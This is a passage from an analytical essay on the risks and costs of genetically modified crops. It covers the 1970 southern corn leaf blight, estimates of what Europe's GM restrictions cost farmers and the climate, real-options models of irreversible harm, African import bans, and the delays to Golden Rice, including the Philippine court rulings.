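The best example of a staple crop failing because it was too uniform comes from conventional breeding. To make hybrid maize, seed companies must stop one parent plant from pollinating itself, and they used to pay workers to pull off its pollen-bearing tassels. In the 1950s they began using a natural trait called Texas cytoplasm, which makes the plant's pollen sterile. The trait is carried in a small part of the plant's DNA inherited only from the mother, so breeders could combine it with almost any variety. By 1970 about 85 per cent of American maize carried it.

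It also made the plants highly vulnerable to a toxin from one strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Researchers in the Philippines noticed in the early 1960s that such maize was unusually susceptible, but American breeders did not act on the warning. In 1970 the blight spread north from Florida and the Gulf coast and destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop, worth around a billion dollars. Some southern farms lost more than half their crop. Seed companies went back to ordinary cytoplasm and hand labour, grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places, and largely ended the epidemic within two years.

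The blight supports part of the ruin argument. Many varieties that looked different failed together because they shared one piece of DNA that made them vulnerable, and a widely used transgene could create the same shared weakness. But no foreign gene was involved, and under the ruin argument conventional breeding is the safer process because harmful variations die out locally. In this case breeders spread a harmful variation across a continent. The quick recovery also fits the Parrott Lab's view that breeders can contain an epidemic.

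No comparable epidemic has been traced to a GM trait. For more than a decade, most American soybeans carried the same inserted piece of DNA, event 40-3-2, and no disease exploited it. This is some evidence that the gene does not create that kind of weakness, but it is not proof, because Texas cytoplasm had also been in use for well over a decade before the epidemic.

Perhaps the closest case to the predicted harms is the whitefly outbreak of 2015, which destroyed a large part of the cotton crop in Punjab, India. Nearly all cotton farmers there grew Bt cotton, which does not protect against whiteflies, and the Bt hybrids may have suited the insects better than older varieties. Late sowing and ineffective pesticides also contributed. The outbreak ruined many farmers, but it stayed within one region of northern India and neighbouring Pakistan and did not return every year on that scale.

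There is little sign that the inserted genes have made ordinary bad years worse. From 2008, the US crop-insurance agency offered lower premiums to farmers who planted certain stacked maize varieties, because yield data, largely from Monsanto, showed smaller losses. David Lobell and colleagues found in 2014 that Midwestern maize had become more sensitive to drought as yields rose, but they attributed this mainly to denser planting. Noack and colleagues suggest that GM crops could lead farmers to rotate crops less, which would leave farms more exposed to bad weather, though nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

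The table sets the harm that occurred beside the question on which the ruin argument depends.

| Prediction | Finding | Scale of harm | Did it spread without limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled spread | Inserted genes persist in bentgrass, feral canola and wild cotton, and entered some Mexican maize; StarLink and LL601 reached food | Local ecological effects; recalls and lawsuits that cost hundreds of millions of dollars | No |
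| Widespread illness from eating the crops | No difference between high- and low-consuming populations; no effect in the larger feeding studies | None shown; rare or slow effects remain possible | No sign of it |
| Harm that grows with scale | Resistant insects and weeds; more herbicide; higher infant mortality downstream in Brazil; disputed effects on American babies | Regional to national; possibly about 500 infant deaths a year in Brazil | No; less spraying would reduce exposure |
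| Fragile staple crops | No epidemic traced to a GM trait; the 1970 blight struck conventionally bred maize | None shown for GM traits; about 15 per cent of one American harvest in 1970 | No |

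## What did Europe's restrictions cost?

Economists estimate what European farmers lost by not planting GM crops by taking the gains of farmers who did plant them and calculating what Europeans would have gained at similar rates. The estimates depend on how large the gains were elsewhere and how closely European farmers would have matched them.

### What farmers gained elsewhere

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies comparing GM soybeans, maize or cotton with conventional ones on farms or in field trials. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 per cent, cut the quantity of pesticide by 37 per cent and raised profits by 68 per cent, after allowing for the higher price of the seed. The two main traits performed quite differently, and the table gives the average effect of each with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

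| | Insect-resistant crops | Herbicide-tolerant crops |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% (18 to 31) | +9% (2 to 17) |
| Pesticide quantity | −42% (−52 to −31) | +2% (−20 to +25) |
| Pesticide cost | −43% (−52 to −35) | −25% (−34 to −17) |
| Profit | +69% (46 to 91) | +64% (−25 to +153) |

The averages are a poor guide to Europe, because farmers in developing countries gained much more. With other factors held constant, their yield gains were 14 percentage points higher than those of farmers in rich countries, and their profit gains were about 60 points higher. Insects destroy more of the harvest in the tropics, and poorer farmers have fewer ways to control them.

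Klümper and Qaim also checked whether industry money had inflated the results. Studies with industry funding reported yield gains only 1.7 percentage points higher than the others, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out a bias of 10 points. Articles in peer-reviewed journals reported gains 12 points higher than other studies. Klümper and Qaim attribute this to weak reports among the other studies, some of them from campaign groups, though journals may also be more likely to publish striking results.

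A harder problem is that farmers choose their own seed. If more skilful farmers buy GM varieties first, part of the varieties' apparent advantage comes from the farmers' skill. Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021), in *The Impacts of GM Foods*, avoided this with a randomized trial of Bt eggplant in Bangladesh. A moth caterpillar bores into the crop's shoots and fruit there, and farmers may spray dozens of times a season. They assigned 100 villages to grow Bt eggplant and 100 to grow a conventional variety, with six farmers in each village. Both groups received the same fertiliser, seedlings raised in the same way and similar training.

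The Bt farmers harvested 51 per cent more, spent 37.5 per cent less on pesticides and earned 128 per cent more after costs. Among farmers with chronic conditions that suggested pesticide poisoning, those who grew the Bt crop were 11.5 percentage points less likely to report a symptom. A public institute developed the crop, and the Bangladeshi and American governments paid for the trial, so industry funding can't explain the result. But the trial lasted one season and used plots of 0.04 hectares, and few European farmers face a pest that damaging.

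Such income gains can also improve diets. Qaim and Kouser (2013), in *Genetically Modified Crops and Food Security*, followed Indian cotton growers over several years and found that Bt cotton reduced food insecurity among them by 15 to 20 per cent.

Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, estimated what happened to whole countries, which field studies don't show. They made three comparisons at once: crops with GM varieties against crops without them, the years before approval against the years after, and countries that approved a crop against countries that did not. The first comparison removes the effect of a subsidy that helps every crop in a country, and the third removes the effect of a worldwide improvement in maize breeding.

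Hansen and Wingender studied 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019 and found that, ten years after approval, yields of the approved crops had risen by about 40 per cent relative to other crops. In a country as warm and poor as India, GM maize would raise national maize yields by an estimated 64 per cent. In a country like the United States, only cotton showed a clear gain. Hansen and Wingender estimated that GM crops added output worth $39 billion in 2019, and would have added another $69 billion if no country had banned their cultivation.

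### Why American yields show so little

American farmers adopted GM crops early and almost completely, so a large yield gain should show up in the national statistics. The National Academies committee that reviewed the health evidence in 2016 also looked at maize, cotton and soybean yields from 1980 to 2011. All three rose throughout the period, but none rose noticeably faster after 1996. The committee added that this did not rule out benefits to farmers.

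Both results can be true, because Bt and herbicide tolerance reduce losses without raising a crop's potential yield. The gain is complete once farmers have adopted the seed. Doug Gurian-Sherman, a critic of GM crops whose work the committee reviewed, estimated that Bt traits had brought American maize 3 to 4 per cent closer to its potential yield, or roughly 0.3 tonnes per hectare on a mid-1990s yield of about 8 tonnes. Conventional breeding and better farming were already adding about 0.1 tonnes a year, so the Bt gain equals about three years of normal progress. Spread over fifteen years of adoption, it adds 0.02 tonnes a year, far too little to distinguish from the effect of the weather.

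Field comparisons can also overstate the benefit of the genes. Seed companies tend to insert them into their best varieties, so a farmer who buys GM seed gets the conventional breeding too. The committee describes trials in North and South Carolina that compared nearly identical maize plants with and without Bt genes and found no difference in yield. In other trials, the benefit depended on how many insects there were. Farmers may also buy the seed for reasons other than yield, such as cheaper or simpler weed control.

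The national evidence for a country like the United States is weaker than it sounds, though. Hansen and Wingender's estimate for maize in such a country is a gain of about 8 per cent over eleven years, with a margin of error from a loss of 9 per cent to a gain of 28 per cent. This range is consistent with both no effect and the moderate gains found in field studies for rich countries.

### What Europe's farmers lost

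The best-known estimates for Europe come from Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. In *Ban on gmos has a high price*, a 2015 interview in the university magazine Resource, he puts the cost of not accepting MON810 maize at more than 130 million euros a year, a figure he calculated in 2007. His 2004 estimate for herbicide-tolerant sugar beet was 100 to 160 million euros a year. Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading reached a larger total in 2011 because they covered five crops, including soybeans and oilseed rape. They estimated that EU farmers were losing between 443 and 929 million euros a year, which is one or two euros per EU resident and well under 1 per cent of the value of EU farm output.

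Estimates like these multiply a gain per hectare by the number of hectares farmers would plant with the crop. Manuel Gómez-Barbero and colleagues surveyed Spanish growers in the early 2000s and found that the extra margin from Bt maize ranged from nothing in some provinces to 122 euros per hectare in Zaragoza, where corn borers do more damage. Even at 122 euros per hectare, a loss of 130 million euros implies more than a million hectares of Bt maize, about fifteen times what EU farmers planted in 2024.

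Adoption on that scale would have required many other countries to have a serious corn borer problem. Spanish farmers, who were free to plant Bt maize throughout, never planted it on much more than a third of their maize land, so Europeans might not have matched the American adoption rate of 87 per cent. High adoption is more plausible for sugar beet, because nearly all American growers switched within a few years of herbicide-tolerant beet becoming widely available in 2008.

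Industry funding matters less to these estimates than critics often suggest. Wesseler said in the interview that industry did not pay him and that the EU had commissioned some of his research. The largest global total comes from Graham Brookes, a consultant whose work Bayer has helped to fund. He estimated that GM crops added $261.3 billion to farm incomes between 1996 and 2020. The European figures don't rely on that total, although they are also calculated by multiplying field results by area.

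Early gains from GM crops may not last, because pests can develop resistance. Hansen and Wingender found that in the countries that have grown GM crops longest, yields levelled off after ten years but did not fall in the next ten. India may have done worse. Keshav Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone argued in 2020 that fertiliser and other changes explained most of the rise in Indian cotton yields, and that farmers there were spending more on pesticides than before they adopted Bt cotton. Estimates that treat the first years' savings as permanent are therefore too high for some pests.

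Europe also has a market for food produced without GM crops, and farmers who supply it can charge more. Labels are enough to support such a market, but a ban saves the cost of keeping the two kinds of crop apart. Rosa Binimelis reported in 2008 that organic maize growing had declined in Catalonia and Aragon after pollen and seed from GM maize got into organic harvests. A full calculation would subtract such losses from Bt growers' gains.

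Price changes also complicate the estimates, because when many farmers harvest more, the price falls and some of the benefit passes to consumers. *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) models this for the whole world. In its preliminary results, GM varieties raise the potential yield of maize by 39 to 46 per cent, but the price of maize falls by only 1.45 per cent and world consumption of farm products rises by 0.28 per cent. Farm wages rise worldwide but fall in Brazil. The model probably understates the benefits because it leaves out animal feed, the main use of both maize and soya.

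European consumers already benefit from part of the price fall because the EU imports GM soya. European livestock farmers benefit too. But GM crops have lowered the world prices at which European maize and rapeseed growers sell, and these growers can't cut their own costs by planting GM varieties.

However, most estimates cover only crops that already existed. BASF, the German chemical company, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012 and soon gave up seeking EU approval for Fortuna, a potato that resists late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine. European potato growers spray against blight many times a season. A successful resistant potato might have been worth more to them than Bt maize was to maize growers, but they never grew one, so there is no farm data from which to measure its value.

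### Greenhouse gases and land abroad

Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim published the largest environmental estimate in 2022. They estimated that growing GM crops in the EU could have prevented emissions equal to 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 7.5 per cent of the EU's agricultural emissions in 2017. Maize accounts for 21 million tonnes of this and rapeseed for 9 million. They summarise the work in *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems.

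Kovak and her co-authors assumed that insect resistance would raise European yields by 9.7 per cent and herbicide tolerance by 6.5 per cent. They applied these gains to five crops and assumed that EU farmers would adopt each trait at the rate American farmers had reached in 2017. Their last and most important assumption was that for every extra tonne grown in Europe, farmers elsewhere would grow one tonne less and need correspondingly less land, so carbon would stay stored in forests and grassland.

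Land use accounts for more than 84 per cent of the saving, according to a summary in Seed World's *Here’s the Real Value Global Seed Testing Networks Deliver*. Without land use, the saving is about 5 million tonnes, or roughly 1 per cent of the EU's agricultural emissions. If each extra tonne of crops grown in Europe replaced only half a tonne grown abroad, the saving would be about 19 million tonnes. The three researchers acknowledge that assuming one-for-one replacement probably exaggerates the benefit. But they think they underestimated it by more when they held adoption outside Europe constant, since European acceptance might have encouraged other countries to plant GM crops.

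Estimates of how much land GM crops save differ widely. Hansen and Wingender calculate that without GM crops the world would have needed 48 million more hectares to produce the same output in 2019. *Genetic modifications associated with sustainability aspects for sustainable developments*, a review, cites one study that puts the figure at 13 million hectares for 2010 and another that puts it at only 3.1 million under a worldwide ban. Much of the gap arises because the studies measured different things. Producing the same harvest without GM crops would take a lot of land, but a real ban would raise food prices, so people would buy less and less extra land would be needed. The ban study also found that raising adoption to American levels would save just 0.8 million hectares worldwide, which suggests that the land-use part of the European estimate is too high.

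Using data from 145 countries, Huang and You (2024) estimated in *The Unexpected Impact of Genetically Modified Crops on Global Carbon Emissions* that GM crops had instead increased agricultural emissions by 7.4 per cent. They attributed the increase to farmers expanding onto poorer land, which needed more fertiliser and energy. Their study is a working paper, and the expansion may have had other causes. Hansen and Wingender found that soybean areas were already growing before GM varieties arrived and that Chinese demand drove much of the later growth. EU farmers also have much less spare land than Brazilian farmers. Europe's restrictions probably did increase emissions, but 33 million tonnes is close to an upper limit unless Europe's example would have changed policy elsewhere.

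### How much permanent harm is worth risking?

So far the estimates cover only losses to farmers and the climate. A government might accept such losses to avoid irreversible harm. Economists analyze this choice with real options, a method borrowed from finance that treats the right to approve a crop like an option to buy a share. Waiting has value because the government may learn something that changes its mind, and it gives up that value by approving the crop.

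*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) models a government that knows a crop's benefits but fears an irreversible cost. A simplified version of the model shows why the benefits need to exceed that cost by a margin.

1. Suppose a crop's benefits are worth 100 million euros in total, and there is an even chance that it does permanent damage of an unknown amount G. If the government had to decide today once and for all, it should approve when 100 exceeds half of G, so it could tolerate damage of up to 200 million.
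2. Now suppose research will settle whether the damage is real. Nobody knows when the answer will come, but the average wait is ten years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a euro received on that uncertain date is worth about 67 cents today.
3. If the government waits, it will approve only if the research rules out the damage. Waiting is therefore worth half of 100 million, multiplied by 0.67, or about 33 million.
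4. Approving now is better only if 100 minus half of G is more than 33. The most damage the government should tolerate falls from 200 million to about 133 million.

At that limit the expected damage is 67 million euros, so the benefits must be one and a half times the damage. If the average wait were two years, waiting would be worth about 45 million and the limit would fall to 109 million. Delay makes most sense when an answer is coming soon, and is harder to defend when nobody is doing research that could provide one.

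In another version of the method, the benefits fluctuate from year to year. Wesseler calls the limit the maximum incremental social tolerable irreversible cost:

I\* = W / [β/(β − 1)] + R

Here W is the present value of the benefits that would stop if farmers gave up the crop, and R is the value of any irreversible benefits, such as preventing permanent harm from pesticides. The fraction β/(β − 1) is the hurdle that benefits must clear, and it is always greater than one. It comes from

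β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

where r is the discount rate, δ the rate of return lost by waiting and σ the yearly volatility of the benefits. If r and δ are both 4 per cent and σ is 20 per cent, β is 2 and so is the hurdle. A crop with reversible benefits of 160 million euros could then justify irreversible costs of up to 80 million. If volatility doubles to 40 per cent, the hurdle rises to 3.7 and the limit falls to 43 million.

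Matty Demont, Justus Wesseler and Eric Tollens applied this to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet in 2004. They estimated that Europe was giving up benefits of about 169 million euros a year. They concluded that the moratorium was right if the average household valued the beet's irreversible costs at about one euro a year or more. The EU's fifteen members then had roughly 150 million households, so the forgone benefits were little more than a euro per household before applying the hurdle. They were about 90 euros a hectare across nearly two million hectares of beet.

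Critics of Europe's restrictions rarely mention how low this threshold is. Many Europeans say in surveys that they would pay more than a euro a year to avoid GM food, and on that basis the moratorium passes the test. But the threshold only shows how large the harm would have to be, not whether it exists, and a shopper's dislike of GM sugar is different from permanent damage to wild plants. A government that relied on this result would still need to identify the damage and give some reason to think that avoiding it is worth a euro per household.

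The method accounts for irreversibility, but it leads to a different kind of rule than the ruin argument because it treats the irreversible cost as finite. If G were infinite, research would have no value unless it could reduce the probability of ruin to exactly zero, so a reason to wait would become a permanent ban.

Wesseler and Zilberman also cite the philosopher Henk van den Belt, who uses Pascal's wager to illustrate why infinite stakes can't help us choose between two options when both carry them. If any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to worship God, then any chance that a jealous Odin would punish God's worshippers forever makes it irrational.

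### Did Europe hold back African farmers?

Hansen and Wingender found that bans cost sub-Saharan Africa the most, because the region is warm and relatively poor and grows a lot of maize and cotton. If European policy caused those bans, Europe's restrictions did far more harm abroad than at home.

Zambia is the most famous case. During a severe food shortage in 2002, when well over two million Zambians needed help, the government refused American maize because it might be genetically modified. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted such grain if it was milled so that nobody could plant it, but Zambia refused even milled grain. President Levy Mwanawasa called the maize poison. His scientific advisers had visited several countries and reported that the safety of genetically modified maize was uncertain, and officials also worried about the effects on local maize varieties and exports to Europe.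 Relief agencies had to find other food. Nobody has established how many people, if any, died because of the refusal.

American officials blamed Europe, and European officials denied putting pressure on Zambia. Zambia sold Europe very little maize apart from baby corn, and the EU did not require labels on meat from animals that had eaten GM feed. The risk to its exports was small, although Zambian officials may sincerely have thought otherwise. They also gave health as a reason, and worry about exports can't explain why they refused flour that hungry people in Zambia would have eaten.

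In Kenya, European influence came through a French study. In November 2012 the cabinet banned imports of GM food, citing Séralini's rat study, published two months earlier. The ban stayed in place for almost nine years after the study was retracted. During that time Kenya approved Bt cotton, which farmers began planting in 2020. President William Ruto's cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, during a drought, but opponents challenged the decision in court. A judge dismissed one challenge in November 2023, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal again suspended the change while it considered an appeal.

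Delays like these may have led to deaths. Wesseler and colleagues used a real-options model in 2017 to study GM crops waiting for approval in Africa. They estimated that each year of delay in approving an insect-resistant cowpea cost Nigeria between $33 million and $46 million and led to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The range of deaths is wide because it is hard to estimate how many more children survive when harvests are larger. Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019.

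There is some direct evidence that export fears influenced governments. According to Hansen and Wingender, Mexico permitted GM soybeans in 2012 but quickly reversed the decision because honey producers feared losing European customers. They also cite the political scientist Robert Paarlberg, who argues that many African governments ban GM crops with exports to Europe in mind. European aid agencies and campaign groups probably influenced governments too, since they helped shape African biosafety laws and public opinion.

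Nobody has compared African countries in a way that separates European influence from the other reasons for a ban. South Africa has planted GM maize since the late 1990s and still sells large amounts of fruit and wine to Europe, so access to the European market did not depend on staying free of GM crops. According to *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate*, recent reforms in several African countries reflect growing evidence about how the crops perform. Burkina Faso gave up Bt cotton in the mid-2010s because its fibres were too short, a commercial problem unrelated to European rules.

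Lifting a ban would not have produced the whole estimated gain. The $69 billion estimate covers every country with a ban and assumes that farmers there would adopt GM seed as quickly as farmers elsewhere did. Many African smallholders save their own seed or can't afford to buy it each year, and breeders would first have to put the genes into varieties that suit local conditions. Europe probably bears some responsibility for Africa's losses, but its share could be anything from a small fraction to most of them.

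## Why was Golden Rice delayed, and what did the delay cost?

Critics of precaution cite Golden Rice more often than any other crop, because malnourished children would benefit from it more than farmers would. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain, so people who eat little besides rice can run short of vitamin A. The deficiency can blind children and makes them more likely to die of measles and diarrhoea. Scientists first made grain containing beta-carotene more than 25 years ago, but no country's farmers grow it commercially. Critics blame opponents of GM crops for deaths, with estimates ranging from thousands to millions. To check these estimates, we need to know how much of the delay the opponents caused and how many children the rice would have saved.

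### From the first yellow grains to a planting permit

Ingo Potrykus of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology and Peter Beyer of the University of Freiburg got rice grains to make beta-carotene in 1999 and published the result in 2000, according to *Golden Rice*, an encyclopedia entry from Arizona State University. They used genes from daffodils and a bacterium to restart a series of chemical steps that rice normally switches off in the grain. Expectations rose at once. GMWatch's *GM Golden Rice could save a million kids a year* takes its title from a 2000 *TIME* cover and quotes President Bill Clinton's claim that the rice could save 40,000 lives a day. That would be 14.6 million lives a year, more than the number of children under five who died each year from all causes at the time.

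The first version of Golden Rice had about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, far too little to meet a toddler's need for vitamin A on its own. Nutritionists then assumed that the body needs 12 micrograms of beta-carotene to make one of vitamin A, so a toddler who needs 300 micrograms of vitamin A a day would have had to eat 2.25 kilograms of dry rice. Wesseler and Zilberman report Greenpeace's claim that a two-year-old would need about 3 kilograms a day, and the usual reply that rice need not be a child's only source of vitamin A. The reply is fair, but Greenpeace's figure was roughly right for the first version.

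In 2005 scientists at the seed company Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize. Their best plants had 23 times as much beta-carotene and related substances as the first version, so about 120 grams of dry rice would have met the toddler's whole requirement.

Breeders then had to move the new genes from an American variety into varieties that Asian farmers grow. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), in the Philippines, first concentrated on an insertion called GR2R. In field trials in 2012 and 2013, its plants yielded less than comparable local varieties, and IRRI turned to GR2E, which has the same genes at a different place in the rice DNA. In 2017, Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues in India traced part of the trouble with GR2R to where the new DNA had landed, inside a rice gene that helps distribute a growth hormone. Their GR2R plants were stunted and pale. This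 is the kind of unintended effect that Taleb and colleagues warn about, but breeders saw the fault in the field and dropped the insertion before any farmer grew it.

The government-run Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) and IRRI applied for approval of GR2E on 28 February 2017. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States judged it safe to eat between February and May 2018, according to PhilRice. Nobody planned to grow it in those countries, but traces might have turned up in imported rice. The American regulator added that the beta-carotene content was too low for a nutrition claim on a label.

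Philippine regulators allowed a Golden Rice field trial in May 2019. IRRI's *Philippines approves Golden Rice for direct use as food and feed* (2019) announced the food permit on 18 December that year. The planting permit followed on 21 July 2021, according to Manila Bulletin's *DOST supports approval of GMO Golden Rice for commercial propagation*. The Star's *Philippines approves commercial use of genetically engineered rice* (2021) cites IRRI as saying that no other country had approved Golden Rice for commercial growing.

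The rice entered the national seed register in 2022 as Malusog 1. The Philippine Information Agency's *Golden Rice helps reduce vitamin A deficiency in humans* (2022) gives its expected yield as 5 tonnes per hectare. PhilRice gave away seed in provinces with high rates of vitamin A deficiency. Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023) reports that 17 sites produced just over 100 tonnes in the first harvest, which PhilRice used mainly for promotion. PhilRice hoped that by 2027 Golden Rice would make up a tenth of national production and supply every household at risk of deficiency. The Philippines harvests about 20 million tonnes of unmilled rice a year, so a tenth would have been about 20,000 times the first harvest. A regional agriculture office, DA Ilocos, described the rice as not yet in commercial production.

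### The Philippine court cases

On 17 October 2022, MASIPAG (a network of farmers and scientists), Greenpeace Southeast Asia and twelve other petitioners asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear evidence.

On 17 April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permits for both crops, ordered the developers to stop growing and testing them, and told the government to strengthen its risk assessment and monitoring (Pulta, 2024, *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*). It also blocked all applications involving GM organisms until the government had complied. In August 2024, the court deleted one item from the decision out of concern for due process but kept the order against the two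 crops, the Inquirer reports. The deleted item was the general block on applications.

Greenpeace, MASIPAG and others had brought a similar case in 2012 to stop field trials of Bt eggplant, according to the 2024 decision, *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038* (Ong, 2024). The Court of Appeals ruled for them in 2013. In December 2015 the Supreme Court upheld that ruling, struck down the government's GM rules and suspended all applications until officials wrote new rules. In July 2016, after the trials had finished and officials had replaced the rules, the Supreme Court set its own decision aside.

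### Where Golden Rice stands now

PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court in November 2024. According to a US Department of Agriculture report of 1 December 2025, cited in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the court was still reviewing the case, the order remained in force and government projects to support the rice had stopped. In June 2026, Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* mentioned "Supreme Court rulings" that exposed flaws in the 2021 rules. The phrase probably refers to the Court of Appeals decision, which found fault with those rules.

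The rice harvested in a pilot in Ilocos Norte, reported in July 2026, was Zinc Rice 2, a conventionally bred variety that needs no biosafety permit and that the court's ruling does not cover. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) called the crop "Malusog Rice, commonly known as Golden Rice", which would have broken the court's order, but the same article names the harvested variety as Zinc Rice 2. PhilRice's *Healthier rice posts high yield in Ilocos Norte*, the announcement on which ISAAA based its article, describes a high-zinc rice and does not mention Golden Rice. Zinc Rice 2 was approved in 2021, according to Woman.ph's *DA-PhilRice Unveils High-Zinc Rice In Negros*.

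A third nutritious rice, HIZ039, adds to the confusion. It is genetically modified to contain extra iron and zinc. PhilRice applied in October 2025 to grow it commercially and received a permit on 27 April 2026 (PhilRice, 2026). The added genes come from rice and a wild apple, according to ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026). MASIPAG wants the government to suspend HIZ039 too.

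| Rice | Added nutrient | GM crop? | Legal position in the Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Rice (GR2E, Malusog 1) | Beta-carotene | Yes | Planting permit of 2021 revoked in April 2024; appeal pending in December 2025 |
| Zinc Rice 2 (NSIC Rc 648) | Zinc | No | Ordinary registered variety |
| HIZ039 | Iron and zinc | Yes | Planting permit since April 2026 |

The government of Bangladesh has been slow to decide on Golden Rice, though no court there has stopped it. Developers applied for approval in November 2017, and a biosafety committee was still reviewing the application two years later, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines approves nutritionally-enhanced GMO Golden Rice for human consumption*. *Sustainable Nutritional Strategies for Global Health Goals*, which supporters of the crop wrote after the Philippine ruling of August 2024, says Bangladesh needs "only one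 local policy decision" to start growing it. By then the application had been waiting for almost seven years.

### What caused the delay?

Opponents of GM crops could not have caused all of the delay, because for much of the time developers had no rice ready to plant.

| Period | What happened | Main cause of the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | Scientists raised the beta-carotene content | Technical |
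| 2005 to 2014 | Breeders crossed the genes into Asian varieties, then gave up GR2R | Technical, with GM rules adding to it |
| 2014 to February 2017 | Breeders repeated the work with GR2E and collected safety data | Technical and regulatory |
| February 2017 to July 2021 | Philippine regulators assessed GR2E | Regulatory |
| July 2021 to April 2024 | PhilRice multiplied seed and ran pilots | Ordinary rollout |
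| Since April 2024 | Developers have had to stop | Litigation |

Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, who studies agricultural development, argued in 2016 that technical problems were the main cause of the delay. The World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) makes the same case, reporting that researchers still could not develop strains that yielded as well as the rice farmers already grew. The application dates support this view. PhilRice did not ask for permission to release GR2E until 2017, so in 2016 regulators had no finished crop to approve.

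In a 2019 book on Golden Rice, the science writer Ed Regis blames the delay mostly on regulation. He argues that rules based on the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on GM organisms, slowed every stage of the work, and that Greenpeace lacked the power to stop the work. Potrykus also blamed regulation. According to Wesseler and Zilberman, patents caused no delay, although many people had expected them to.

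Regulation also made the technical problems worse. Each insertion needs its own approval, with its own expensive safety studies. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, argue that this pushed developers to choose one insertion and cross it into local varieties. Testing many insertions at once would have given them a better chance of success, but the rules made it too costly. On this account, GR2R failed through bad luck, but its failure caused years of delay because no second candidate was at the same stage. This is plausible, although a small public project might have struggled to develop several insertions in parallel under any rules.

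Conventionally bred zinc rice suggests roughly how long Golden Rice would have taken without GM rules. HarvestPlus, an international programme, began breeding more nutritious crops in 2003. Bangladesh released its first zinc rice in 2013 and the Philippines in 2016, so the work took ten to thirteen years. If Golden Rice had taken as long from 2005, farmers would have had it between 2015 and 2018, three to six years before the Philippine permit. The gap could be as long as ten years, because crossing one known insertion into a local variety should be quicker than breeding for a trait that depends on many genes. Including the two and a half years since the ruling, GM rules and opposition together account for perhaps five to twelve of the nearly 27 years since the first publication.

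Regulators took about six months to grant HIZ039 its planting permit, the final step in approval, whereas Golden Rice waited 19 months between its food permit and its planting permit. Regulators had more experience by 2026, but the comparison suggests that part of Golden Rice's wait was avoidable.

Vandalism did little to delay Golden Rice. On 8 August 2013 protesters trampled a test plot in the Philippines. Common Dreams (2013), which sides with the opponents, says that farmers did it and criticises the press for using the event to accuse sceptics of causing children's deaths. The plot was one of several, and it grew GR2R, which breeders soon gave up because of its yield. The Supreme Court's suspension of all GM applications also made little difference, because it ended within months, before PhilRice had applied for GR2E.

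Campaigners probably had a larger effect by making governments cautious. In Wesseler and Zilberman's model, opponents gain most by raising a new worry just before a decision, because waiting makes most sense when an answer is near. It is hard to tell how many years the campaigners added, since strict rules and public distrust had other causes too. But the cause of the delay in the Philippines since April 2024 is clear, because farmers had the seed and the opponents' lawsuit stopped them from planting it.

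### Did ruin reasoning play a part?

The Philippine judges' reasons resemble the ruin argument more closely than most European official texts do. According to TRT World, the judges held that conflicting scientific views created "potentially severe and grave threats to the welfare of people and the environment". Pulta reports them saying that precaution requires action against "threats of serious and irreversible damage". Bautista, a reporter for the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*, lists three conditions the court applied: uncertainty, possible irreversible harm and possible serious harm. The judges found that scientists had reached no consensus.

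Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) traces the ruling to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the standard statement of ordinary precaution. But Philippine law goes further. Rules that the Supreme Court adopted in 2010 require judges to give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt when full scientific certainty is lacking. This makes uncertainty count against the developer, as Taleb and colleagues would.

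However, the judges didn't claim that Golden Rice might destroy humanity or the biosphere. The Supreme Court came closest in its 2015 eggplant decision, when it warned that genetic contamination could be "disastrous and irreversible", but it meant the effect on the country's own rich biodiversity. The opponents of Golden Rice complained to regulators mostly about poor consultation and the lack of feeding tests and independent risk assessment. Regulators could in principle remedy all of these problems, and the Court of Appeals allowed for new permits once they had.

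Philippine farmers also grow 741,000 hectares of GM maize, and neither court ordered them to stop. A court that thought GM crops threatened global ruin would have stopped the maize first. The ruling is therefore best described as a strict form of ordinary precaution. It places the burden of proof where the ruin argument does, but it applies to much less serious harm. The 2014 paper can't have inspired the ruling's legal basis, which dates from 2010.

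The ruin argument would rule out Golden Rice, so Taleb and colleagues would have to hold that no number of saved children could justify planting it. That position is easier to accept if the children can get vitamin A in other ways, so the alternatives matter both for judging the argument and for estimating the harm caused by the delay.

### The Indian estimate

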